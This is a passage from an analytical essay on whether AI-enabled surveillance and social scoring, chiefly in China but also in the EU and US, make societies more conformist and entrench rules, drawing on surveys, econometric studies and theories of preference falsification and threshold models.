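A company can apply to remove a record after the minimum period if it has corrected the problem and met its legal obligations. The authorities should normally reply within ten working days, and they must remove the record automatically when the maximum period ends. A company that lies in its application gets a new record, which stays public for three years. These time limits weaken the case for PERSISTENCE, at least for individual penalties, because a punished company can eventually clear its record.

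The State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), dated 29 March, covers the rating of companies, not ordinary citizens. Government departments will generally grade companies from A to D at least once a year, under published rules, and companies can object to their grades. Officials must find and clean up unauthorised local ratings by the end of 2026. The plan is meant to gradually combine the many existing ratings into one system.

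A national law could give these systems a firmer basis, but China has not enacted one. The government published a draft in November 2022. Its stated purposes include promoting the core socialist values that also govern chatbots. The 2025 guidelines called for passing the law, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, which tracks the draft, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Legislative Plan* (2026), which sets out the national legislature's work for the year, does not mention the law, even among the bills that need more preparation.

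### Why so many people say they approve

In 2018 Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese citizens about social credit. She reported in *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring?* (Good Authority, 2019) that 80 per cent approved of it and 1 per cent disapproved. Wealthier and better-educated city residents were among its strongest supporters. About three-quarters of respondents considered lack of trust a problem in Chinese society, and many saw social credit as a way to deal with con artists and companies that pollute.

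But most respondents had little experience of being scored by a government. More than 80 per cent used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, while only 7 per cent knew they were in a local government scheme. Even among people who lived in places with a government pilot, just 11 per cent knew they were part of one, according to MERICS. People who like a commercial scheme because it lets them rent a bicycle without a deposit might not like a government scheme that deducts points for a petition.

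Some respondents may also have hidden their opinions, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Kostka thought this unlikely because people expressed similar views in long interviews, but someone who is afraid to criticise the government in a survey may be just as cautious in an interview. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, which summarises another study by Liu, provides some evidence for Kostka's view. Party members and others close to the state were less likely than other people to support social credit. If fear explained most of the approval, one might expect people who could lose government careers to express more approval, although they may have felt safer answering honestly.

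Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested a different explanation, that people approve of these systems because they do not know how officials use them against critics. In a 2019 experiment described in SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, they randomly divided 750 students at three elite universities into four groups. One group learned that social credit could be used to punish a drunk driver who had caused an accident, another learned that it could be used to punish a citizen who had criticised the government, a third learned both, and the fourth learned neither.

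Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the repressive use lowered it by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points, but learning about the drunk driver did not raise it. The drop was larger among students who had heard about social credit only from state media. The researchers also read 646 state media reports on the subject and found that 2.8 per cent were at all negative. Only one mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence.

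Preference falsification distorts this experiment less than it would an ordinary survey. The researchers assigned students to groups at random, so each group should have had about the same share of people hiding their views. The difference between the groups therefore shows a real effect of the information, even if the average of 7.5 is too high. Reading about a punished critic might also have frightened some students into praising the system, in which case private support fell by more than the measured 0.9 points.

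Even so, most of the support remained. The students who learned about repression gave an average of roughly 6.6, and some may sincerely think that safer roads and more honest shops justify punishing a few critics. Students at elite universities differ from other citizens, so the experiment does not show how many people in the rest of the country would agree. But it suggests that the approval in Kostka's survey depended partly on what the government kept out of the news.

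### The European Union's ban on social scoring

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed banning AI for social scoring, in a draft law that Kuo (2024), in *Social Credit System in China*, examines alongside the Chinese systems. The draft covered scoring by public authorities. The final AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, extends the ban to private companies. Under Article 5, nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system for social scoring if all of the following are true:

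- The system evaluates or classifies people or groups over a period of time.
- It does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
- The score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, or that takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

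The last condition separates social scoring from ordinary credit checks. A bank may use AI to assess a borrower's repayment record because the data and the decision both concern debt. A school that rejected a child because of an AI score based on the parents' debts would probably break the law. Rewards are harder to classify. Kostka reported that a high Sesame Credit score could speed up a visa application for Luxembourg, an EU member. The visa is unrelated to shopping, but faster treatment for one applicant is unfavourable to others only if it makes them wait longer or lose something they would have had.

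The AI Act's ban might not cover a European copy of Meritown. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. In Meritown, officials wrote the rules, neighbourhood staff reported the conduct, and software could simply add up the scores. A European city that did the same could argue that it was not using AI, though it would still have to comply with other laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination.

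### Whether scoring has changed how people live

Some uses of social credit are clear attempts to narrow pluralism. In Inner Mongolia, the authorities threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that had introduced a compulsory curriculum in Mandarin, according to MERICS. At least ten local governments have included penalties for petitioners or protesters in their schemes. These measures threaten people's freedom to raise their children in their own culture and to challenge the government.

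Scores may also change how neighbours treat each other. In a nationwide online survey of 2,028 people that Xu, Kostka and Cao analysed, 62 per cent said they would see a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them. If people do behave this way, someone with an unpopular way of life could lose friends as well as heating discounts, without any further action by the state. But the respondents were only imagining a friend's low score, and few people in China know even their own score.

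The effect on people's actual conduct appears to be much smaller. People in Kostka's survey said they had changed their behaviour in only a few areas, such as mobile payments, online shopping and obeying traffic rules. Most of these changes are compatible with any religion or political opinion.

Meritown's own figures can't show whether people's lives became more alike. *Trusting by Numbers* analyses what the rules reward and punish, but does not measure this. In his dissertation on the city, *Governing Everything*, Liu found that officials' need for proof of good governance shaped the data, that agencies collected it only from certain groups, and that people constantly challenged the scores. He compares the result to a zoo, a controlled environment that does not represent life in the wild. A rise in recorded volunteering in Meritown could mean that residents became more generous, or that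 public servants needed points for promotion.

The best test would compare how people worshipped, protested and raised their children before and after a scheme began, in cities with scores and in similar cities without them. Meritown is strong evidence that officials will score people against a moral ideal, but until someone makes that comparison, it is weak evidence that the scores make people live by it.

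The Wire China (2023) reported that local scoring had stalled by 2023 because agencies kept their data to themselves, standards differed and officials resisted. Kostka told the magazine that scoring individual citizens was "almost impossible" even for China's capable local governments. AI could do some of the laborious work of scoring, such as the village woman's daily rounds with pen and paper, if people's phones or cameras supplied the records, but it would not by itself get rival agencies to share their data.

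## Whether AI surveillance makes people conform

Scoring in Chinese cities still relies heavily on neighbours and clerks to write things down. Camera networks and facial recognition rely less on human record-keeping, so they are a better test of the claims that AI lets a government steer a whole society (CAPABILITY) and that people then live and think more alike (NARROWING).

Evidence that surveillance stops protests does not show that it makes people obedient in daily life or changes what they believe. If the police can identify everyone who joins a march, a strike organiser might call off her next one because she expects officers at her door the night before. She might become more careful in daily life, paying every fine and avoiding political jokes, while still thinking that strikes are justified. Or she might come to believe that strikes are wrong. Cancelled marches may be enough for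 a government that only wants to stay in power, but one that wants to realise an ideal of society also needs obedience in daily life, and probably belief.

### Facial recognition and unrest

Police buy more AI where they expect unrest, which makes it hard to measure whether the AI reduces unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *AI-tocracy*. They collected almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They measured unrest with an automated database of news reports, which listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

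When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, police purchases of AI over the next three months rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because purchases rose after unrest, a simple comparison of the two could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot control. An algorithm searched 18 kinds of weather data for combinations that predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere was one of its three main predictors. The researchers then compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in prefectures with more and less police AI.

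One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect on the number of incidents by about a quarter. Weather that would bring eight extra incidents to a prefecture with an average amount of AI would bring about six to a prefecture with one standard deviation more. The reduction was at least half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the AI had no clear effect.

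The result does not seem to arise simply because better-run prefectures buy AI, since the effect of the weather did not fall measurably when hospitals, schools and state banks bought facial recognition. Past unrest and local leaders' career ambitions did not explain the result either. However, prefectures did not acquire AI at random, and the police may have introduced other measures at the same time. The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest analysis it narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, though it meets the threshold once the researchers account for population.

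Censors could have distorted the figures by keeping some unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally allowed reports of local unrest in this period, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, even though some of these are more sensitive than others.

Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This supports the argument that AI reduces a ruler's dependence on other people. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end in 2020, so they cover only an older generation of systems.

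### Why cameras need people and software

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, suggests why cameras alone do so little to deter protest. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street images from 577,637 places in China, then compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. Cameras discouraged protest only within 200 metres on the most heavily watched blocks, and some protesters may have moved a few hundred metres away.

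Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The paper's explanation is that a camera makes people cautious while they can see it, but facial recognition also lets the police identify an organiser and visit them before a crowd forms.

Two studies with different data found that facial recognition matters and cameras alone do not, which makes the finding more credible. But the street-image study reports only an association, and a city that buys facial recognition may also employ more police. Zhang and Pan compiled the protest data from Chinese social media posts from 2010 to 2017, so this evidence is even older than that of Beraja and colleagues.

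Identifying a person is useful to a government only if somebody acts on it. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each monitor a small group of households and settle disputes. According to Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes*, human agents like these stop complaints from growing into unrest, but adding cameras does not.

Grid workers can neglect their duties, just as teachers and clerks can quietly ignore orders. The sociologist Han Zhang used 51,611 procurement contracts to study how cities prevent this. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes how grid workers now carry phones that track their movements and must upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Protests fell in cities that began to monitor grid workers this way. AI can therefore strengthen a government's control by making its officials easier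 to command, without replacing them.

### Cameras that look for behaviour

The cameras in these studies could at most help the police recognise a face. Chinese authorities are now adding vision and language models to millions of older cameras, according to *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times investigation. An officer can type a description, such as a woman wearing a red hat, and get the matching clips without watching hours of footage. Some systems automatically raise an alarm when a crowd forms or someone on a bridge seems about to jump.

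The upgrades follow an order that the public security minister issued in 2024 after a series of violent attacks. The political scientist Minxin Pei told the Financial Times that the older system made it hard to infer the intentions of people not already on a watch list.

Zhang (2026) reported in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that companies at a police equipment exhibition in Beijing showed cameras they claimed could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". These claims are doubtful, because a fast pulse does not reveal whether someone is planning a protest or late for work. But even without reading minds, police can benefit from software that spots a crowd within seconds, because officers can then reach a march while it is still small.

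Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. The force says that officers will review whatever the system flags and that it will keep personal data for at most six months (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). The force also says the network's purposes include protecting national security, a category that has covered peaceful political activity in Hong Kong since 2020.

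### Whether rising protest counts show that surveillance fails

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues argued in June 2026 that AI has not given China's government the control that many people feared. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that recorded dissent kept rising as digital surveillance deepened. It cites the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organisation Freedom House that finds protests through news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. The monitor recorded 3,704 events in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025, a rise of 44 per cent (Freedom House, *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11*).

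The count has since fallen. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) reports 846 events between April and June 2026, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026) reports 948 in the next three months, 33 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Because the count has both risen and fallen, its direction alone doesn't prove whether surveillance works.

Freedom House thinks censorship explains much of the fall. In February 2026 the internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide posts that incite "negative feelings". Posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by an estimated 50 per cent. Censors were already removing many posts before this campaign. Two-thirds of a sample of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from the second half of 2025 had disappeared.

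Even a perfect count of protests would not show whether surveillance deters them, because people's reasons for protesting also change. Suppose a weak economy would have raised the number of protests from 1,000 a year to 2,000, but surveillance stopped 500 of them. The count would still rise to 1,500. China's economy has slowed, and there were 60 per cent more protests over unpaid wages in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year than a year earlier. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing some dissent.

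The counts do refute the stronger claim that surveillance has made Chinese people passive. But most recorded protests concern money or property. Between April and June 2026, homeowners led 36 per cent of them, often over management fees, and workers led 24 per cent. People can demand their wages without proposing a different kind of society. The UK government's *Country policy and information note* (2026) reports that the Communist Party does not tolerate protests that challenge its leadership. Even protests about money carry risks. Freedom House has found evidence of repression in 48 per cent of protests by small businesses since January 2025, up from 39 per cent before then.

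Some protesters do argue about values. In June 2026, people in Chongqing gathered outside the home of a man whom animal rights activists accused of adopting cats and dogs to abuse and kill them. The police detained some protesters on the first day, which drew more people. The protest continued for four days before the authorities broke it up and removed hashtags about it. When a crowd forms in hours, the police have little time to identify its organisers. If facial recognition works by finding organisers early, it probably does more damage to groups that plan for months, such as unions and churches, which are also the groups best able to keep a minority's way of life going.

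### Compliance in daily life

In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan study how people responded to two pilot surveillance projects in China, using national social surveys that happened to coincide with them. New surveillance significantly increased compliance, but the effect faded over time, and strengthening the surveillance did not sustain it. Chen and Zhan, who also did fieldwork, explain that people at first watch themselves and each other more closely, but later get used to the monitoring and revise their view of how risky it is to disobey.

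This decline is a problem for a government that hopes to remake society through surveillance, because the changes in behaviour would have to last much longer than people's first reaction to a camera. If people relax because they learn that punishment is rare, a government might slow the decline by using software that detects more offences. Officials would then have to punish more people and deal with their anger. The surveys may exaggerate the initial effect, since new surveillance could make people more reluctant to admit that they break rules.

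Surveillance can discourage political activity even when people do not resent it much. Xu (2023) ran an experiment with more than 500 Chinese students, in which some learned about digital surveillance and others about surveillance by people. Both kinds deterred political participation, but digital surveillance did less harm to students' trust in each other and to their view of the government's legitimacy. Xu argues that this is because no person intrudes on their private lives. A government that replaces informers like the Stasi's with software may be able to frighten its critics while losing less legitimacy.

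Zhan and Chen (2025) found that Chinese citizens accept cameras in public places but are much less supportive of the government monitoring their phones.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or conduct because they may be watched or punished. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* found that surveillance in Kazakhstan raised self-censorship by 3.3 percentage points on average, and that the entire effect came from people who followed foreign media. A small average effect can still mean a serious loss for pluralism, because people who read foreign news are among those most likely to introduce unfamiliar ideas. If they keep quiet, their neighbours will hear fewer alternatives to the government's view.

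### Whether surveillance changes what people believe

Learning about surveillance can make people like their government less. In a survey experiment in China, *Knowing Is Disturbing* found that information about digital surveillance and censorship slightly increased people's negative emotions and greatly reduced their positive ones. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that heavy surveillance and censorship may undermine the public trust that a stable government depends on.

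But a government can influence beliefs indirectly by silencing the people who argue for other views. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* compares Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance at different times. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on security, arrest more political activists, and provide fewer public goods. The paper's explanation is that a government that cannot identify its opponents has to keep the whole population reasonably content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

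This finding supports NARROWING more strongly than the studies of compliance do, because an arrested activist cannot persuade anybody. Any resulting change in belief could take a generation, so surveys that cover a few years would probably miss it.

### Xinjiang

The authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, combined surveillance with mass detention. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines a phone app that connected police and other officials to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathers data about people and flags those it classes as possible threats. Human Rights Watch obtained the app in early 2018 and reverse-engineered it to find out what officers were meant to look for.

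The platform treated much lawful behaviour as suspicious. It could direct officers to investigate someone who used an unusual amount of electricity, rarely talked to the neighbours or avoided using the front door. Collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm" counted against a person, and so did using WhatsApp. Some of the checks were very simple, such as whether a driver was the registered owner of the car.

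Officers questioned the people whom the platform flagged, searched their phones and recorded the results in the app. They detained some people and sent them to political education camps, as Human Rights Watch reported in 2018. Researchers estimate that the camps held about a million people at their peak. Detainees had to learn Mandarin, praise the Communist Party and give up religious practices. The Chinese government called the camps vocational training centres and said that they prevented terrorism, which had killed civilians in Xinjiang in earlier years. But that does not explain why officials would treat people as threats for keeping to themselves or giving generously to mosques.

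Xinjiang is the clearest case of a government using surveillance to limit how people live. The campaign there affected 13 million Turkic Muslims, according to Human Rights Watch. People who can be sent to a camp for an ordinary religious act have a strong reason to give it up, whatever they believe.

AI's contribution is much harder to judge. Much of the pressure to conform came from checkpoints, home visits and detention, and a simple database could have applied many of the platform's rules. Earlier governments also suppressed religious minorities without computers. The platform helped officials sort through millions of people and choose whom to investigate, but people's fear depended on what the police did next. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the camps changed detainees' beliefs, because anyone who wants to be released has a strong reason to pretend.

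### Selling surveillance to other governments

China built its surveillance system over decades, on top of neighbourhood committees and local police who already knew most residents. Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI may therefore change other countries more than it has changed China. A government without such a network can now buy cameras, facial recognition and software as one package. They cite interest from Myanmar's military rulers and from elected governments in Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. They add that a facial-recognition network linked to a national identity database is difficult to remove, even after the government that bought it loses power. If that is right, surveillance exports also give some support to PERSISTENCE.

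Repression within China may help its companies sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Two years after such a contract, these firms had also produced almost 50 per cent more software, including programs for ordinary commercial customers.

The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) is more cautious, arguing that imported equipment does improve authoritarian governments' surveillance, but that China's strength comes from combining technology with the Communist Party's organisation, which reaches into neighbourhoods and workplaces. The research on grid workers supports this view, since Chinese cities got better results when they also supervised the people on patrol.

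Both views could be right. A government that buys a ready-made system might remain far weaker than China's and still gain more from the purchase, because it started with less. Carrozza and colleagues give a plausible argument, but they don't measure the effect. To test it, researchers would need records of unrest and police purchases in the importing countries, like those Beraja and colleagues collected in China.

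### Screening visa holders' speech in the United States

Democracies can also use AI to look for unwelcome opinions. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department had begun a programme called "Catch and Revoke". It would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That month, immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in her university's newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza.

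The administration argued that a visa is a privilege and that the government may remove foreigners who support terrorism. Most governments refuse entry to people they consider dangerous, and software that finds a threat among millions of posts could save lives. But software can easily misclassify criticism of a war as support for a terrorist group, and officials may not want to distinguish the two.

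The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association challenged the arrests and deportations in a federal court in Boston. Professors who were not US citizens testified that they had cancelled trips, stayed away from protests or held back articles. The government had arrested only a few academics, but many others changed what they did. The testimony provides direct accounts of a chilling effect, although witnesses in a lawsuit are not a random sample.

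An immigration official also testified that most of the names his team examined came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hostility to Israel and Jews. Because the government relied heavily on a list that private individuals compiled, the case is weaker evidence about AI than the name "Catch and Revoke" suggests.

On 30 September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment's free speech protections by targeting noncitizens for their political views. In January 2026 he ordered protection for certain members of the two associations, allowing them to challenge a change in their immigration status as retaliation.

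The ruling concerned what the government did to people because of their speech, and did not decide whether it may use AI to read their posts. Three labour unions raised that question in a separate lawsuit in New York in October 2025. They said members had deleted posts and avoided union activity online because they feared the government was monitoring them.

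## Why changes in morality depend on people breaking rules

The union members who deleted their posts had broken no law, but other people have broken laws that most of their neighbours supported, and some of them helped change their neighbours' minds. If a government could detect and punish every offence, fewer people would live in forbidden ways, as NARROWING predicts. NARROWING could then lead to PERSISTENCE, because everyone else would have less chance to find out that a rule was wrong, and a bad rule could last longer.

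### Mill's experiments in living

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people need different "experiments of living" for the same reason they need different opinions. People make mistakes, and most of what they believe is only half true. They can correct an opinion by comparing it with others. Mill thought they could correct a way of life the same way, as long as somebody was free to try a different one.

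Mill accepted that custom is some evidence of what earlier generations learned. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have drawn the wrong lesson from it. Even a sound custom may be wrong for an unusual person. Mill compared this to finding shoes that fit, which requires having them made to measure or choosing from a whole warehouse, and he doubted that finding a life that fits was any easier.

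John Stuart Mill admitted that few people's experiments would improve on what everyone else does. He still thought that people who don't want to experiment should let others do so, because every good custom began with someone trying it first. People who don't experiment also can't judge beforehand which experiments they will be grateful for.

Mill thought that the more alike people become, the more they demand that everyone resemble them, so resistance to uniformity could succeed only in the early stages. His main historical example, China, is a poor one. He believed that the country had made its people alike and therefore had not changed for thousands of years, but in that time the Chinese adopted Buddhism, invented printing and overthrew several dynasties. Mill explains well how people learn from each other's lives, but he does not show that a uniform society stops changing.

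### Living against the law first

In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the law professor Jon Penney apply a similar argument to AI. They imagine a system that, like a speed camera for every rule, would identify people who litter or jaywalk and fine them immediately. They worry about how such a system would have affected the moral acceptance of same-sex relationships and cannabis.

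Both were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Over decades, many people came to see them as morally acceptable while they were still illegal, and legalisation followed. Schneier and Penney argue that this required a counterculture whose members could experiment and eventually show everyone else that morality could change.

In 1960, someone who had never knowingly met a gay couple had little reason to doubt the common claim that such couples were sick or dangerous. Couples who lived together anyway, and later told their families and workmates, gave people a reason to doubt it. A society can also learn from experiments that go badly. Some of the evidence cannabis users provided was unfavourable, because some of them became dependent on the drug.

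Schneier and Penney write that social progress becomes "impossible" to the extent that surveillance chills such experiments. Two examples, both chosen because the change happened, don't support so strong a conclusion. The law sometimes changes before most people's moral views do. The US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, but in a Gallup poll the following year only about a fifth of Americans approved of such marriages. Even so, the case began with Richard and Mildred Loving breaking the law. They married in Washington, D.C., and went home to Virginia, where their marriage was a crime and the sheriff arrested them.

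### Why an unpopular rule can look popular

People who break a rule openly also show others who dislike it that they are not alone. This matters because preference falsification can hide how many of them there are. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, modelled how it can keep an unpopular government in power. In his model, each person takes the public position y that gives the highest value of

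V = R(y) + N(y | x)

where x is the position the person would take in a secret ballot. R is the effect on the person's reputation, including any rewards and punishments. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as the public position moves further from the private one. The formula leaves out how much the person would benefit from a change of government. One voice among millions hardly affects the outcome, so Kuran assumes that people ignore this benefit when they decide what to say.

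Speaking out harms a person's reputation less when more people take the same side. Suppose a woman dislikes a law, and keeping quiet about it harms her self-respect by 4 points. Speaking out would harm her by 10 points if she were alone, but by one point less for every ten other people who speak. She will keep quiet until more than 60 others have spoken. If surveillance adds 3 points to the harm from speaking, she will wait for more than 90, even though her opinion of the law is the same.

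Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure, but 16 months later he had fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told his associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Kuran argues that many Iranians had hidden their dislike of the Shah until enough others revealed theirs. His *Now out of Never* gives a similar account of Eastern Europe in 1989, where people had misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

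People can also pretend to support a revolution. As the Shah weakened, many of his supporters began supporting Khomeini, whose government then imposed a strict religious ideal of its own. A sudden change in what people say in public may therefore reflect what they always wanted, or only what is now safe to say. Kuran adds that new revolutionary governments tend to repress dissent because their leaders remember how quickly support for the old government collapsed.

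### How one person can decide whether a hundred act

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how much can depend on a single person. It describes 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before he or she will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number.

The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. Two people are now rioting, which is enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 people are rioting.

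Suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing a crowd of radicals when all 100 rioted, and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens when only one did.

In mathematical terms, let r(t) be the number of people who have joined by step t, and let F(n) be the number whose thresholds are n or lower. Then

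r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

In the original crowd, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2, and so on up to F(99), which is 100. After the change, F(1) is 1, so the number of rioters stays at 1.

The same reasoning applies to people who want to change a moral rule. Suppose 60 out of 100 people privately want a law repealed, and their thresholds for saying so in public run from 0 to 59. The other 40 support the law and will never speak against it.

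| What the government does | People who speak out | People who want repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Silences the person with threshold 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Silences the person with threshold 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Silences the person with threshold 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Frightens all 60 into waiting for one more person | 0 | 60 |

A government can hide that most people want a law repealed if it silences one early dissenter. It can get the same result by making everyone slightly more cautious, without arresting anybody. A minister who then sees no dissent may sincerely believe the law is popular. In China, facial recognition seems to work partly by helping the police find organisers, who are often the people everyone else is waiting for, before a crowd forms.

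Real people are less predictable than Granovetter's crowd, which makes them harder to silence. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups of 100 people with an average threshold of 25. When people followed their thresholds exactly, nearly everyone joined in only a quarter of the groups. When people occasionally acted before reaching their thresholds, or held back after reaching them, everyone joined within about 25 steps. In groups of 1,000, this took about ten steps, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who acts on impulse.

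Randomness did not always increase the number of people who joined. When thresholds were evenly spread except for one missing at random, about half the people took part on average with or without randomness. But randomness made turnout vary less from group to group, so a near-total failure like Granovetter's became less likely. Macy and Evtushenko did not include police in their simulations. If a government used AI to delete an impulsive post before many people saw it, the post could not encourage anyone else to speak.

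### Evidence that people hold back when watched

In June 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the US National Security Agency was collecting huge amounts of data from the internet. Penney used the news to study chilling effects in a 2016 article. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, using a list of terms that the Department of Homeland Security looked for on social media. He then compared how often people viewed the articles before and after the leaks, using data that covered 32 months and more than 81 million views.

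Allowing for the earlier trend, views immediately fell by more than 30 per cent. Much of the month-to-month variation came from the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Without it, the drop was just under 25 per cent. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent at the same time, so a general decline leaves about 10 percentage points unexplained. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 might explain some of the rest, if it temporarily increased interest in terrorism shortly before the leaks.

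Evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Without the Hamas article, monthly views rose by about 41,000 each month before the leaks and fell by about 26,000 each month afterwards. With it included, the trend did not change significantly. Penney also cites a study by Sören Preibusch, who found that changes in people's privacy habits after the leaks soon faded. In an experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform.

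More recent research concerns abortion, on which Americans' moral views are deeply divided. After the US Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many women feared that the police could use their period-tracking apps as evidence against them. *The Chilling Effects of Dobbs* (Penney, Citron and Ingber, 2025) found that Google searches and Wikipedia views related to these apps fell after the decision. Like the earlier Wikipedia study, it compared behaviour before and after an event and was not an experiment. Both studies measured what people looked up, so they do not show whether anyone gave up a way of living.

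Penney thinks that people hold back largely because they tend to conform when they feel threatened, often without realising it. His book *Chilling Effects* (2025) criticises conventional theories, which assume that people rationally weigh the risk of punishment. In *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), he named four things that strengthen this effect: being observed, being unsure of the rules or of who is collecting data, being personally threatened, and facing a powerful opponent. AI could make observation more constant and threats more personal. If Penney is right, people would then avoid some conduct that is legal but unusual. He also suggests that people evolved this tendency because those who conformed were more likely to survive, but this is more speculative than his findings about online behaviour.

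If surveillance mainly silences people with unfamiliar ideas, as it seems to in Kazakhstan, it may stop the people who would act first. But no study has shown that surveillance stopped a change in morality. To show this, researchers would have to find out about experiments that people never tried.

### When reform can happen without rule-breakers

Strict enforcement might get bad laws repealed sooner. President Ulysses S. Grant made this argument in his 1869 inaugural address, and it is plausible for laws that most people break. If cameras fined every driver who went slightly over the speed limit, voters would soon demand a higher limit. But this depends on free elections, and on officials fining powerful people too.

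The law must also affect enough voters, and most would never be at risk from a law against a small minority's relationships. If the threat of punishment made the minority obey, newspapers would have no trials to report and the law would seem to do no harm. Making people's behavior more visible could even lead to more prohibitions. Schneier on Security's *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018) argues that people need to be able to do harmless things, such as gambling or dancing, out of sight of those who would campaign against them.

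Another objection is that much rule-breaking, such as burglary, only does harm and teaches society nothing. Mill agreed that society may stop people from harming others. He thought a newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that someone who said so to an angry mob outside a dealer's house could be punished. A government could follow this principle by using AI surveillance only against crimes such as assault, theft and fraud.

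That would leave most experiments in living alone, as long as officials could not stretch the definition of harm. In the 1850s, American law treated people who hid escaped slaves as violating the owners' property rights. Supporters of laws against homosexuality long argued that these laws protected children and families. Independent courts and a free press can challenge such claims, but courts would also need the power to stop officials from using the system for new purposes.

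Reform can also come through argument alone. In 1893 nearly 32,000 women in New Zealand signed petitions for the right to vote, and they won it that year without having to vote illegally first. A government could enforce all its laws and still let anyone campaign to change them. For this to work, people need free speech and a legislature that answers to voters. A secret ballot also helps because it lets people express what Kuran calls their private preferences, the choices they would make if their votes were secret. A referendum could show that 60 out of 100 people wanted a law repealed, even if none had dared to say so. But somebody has to propose the referendum, and a politician who sees no public dissent has little reason to do so.

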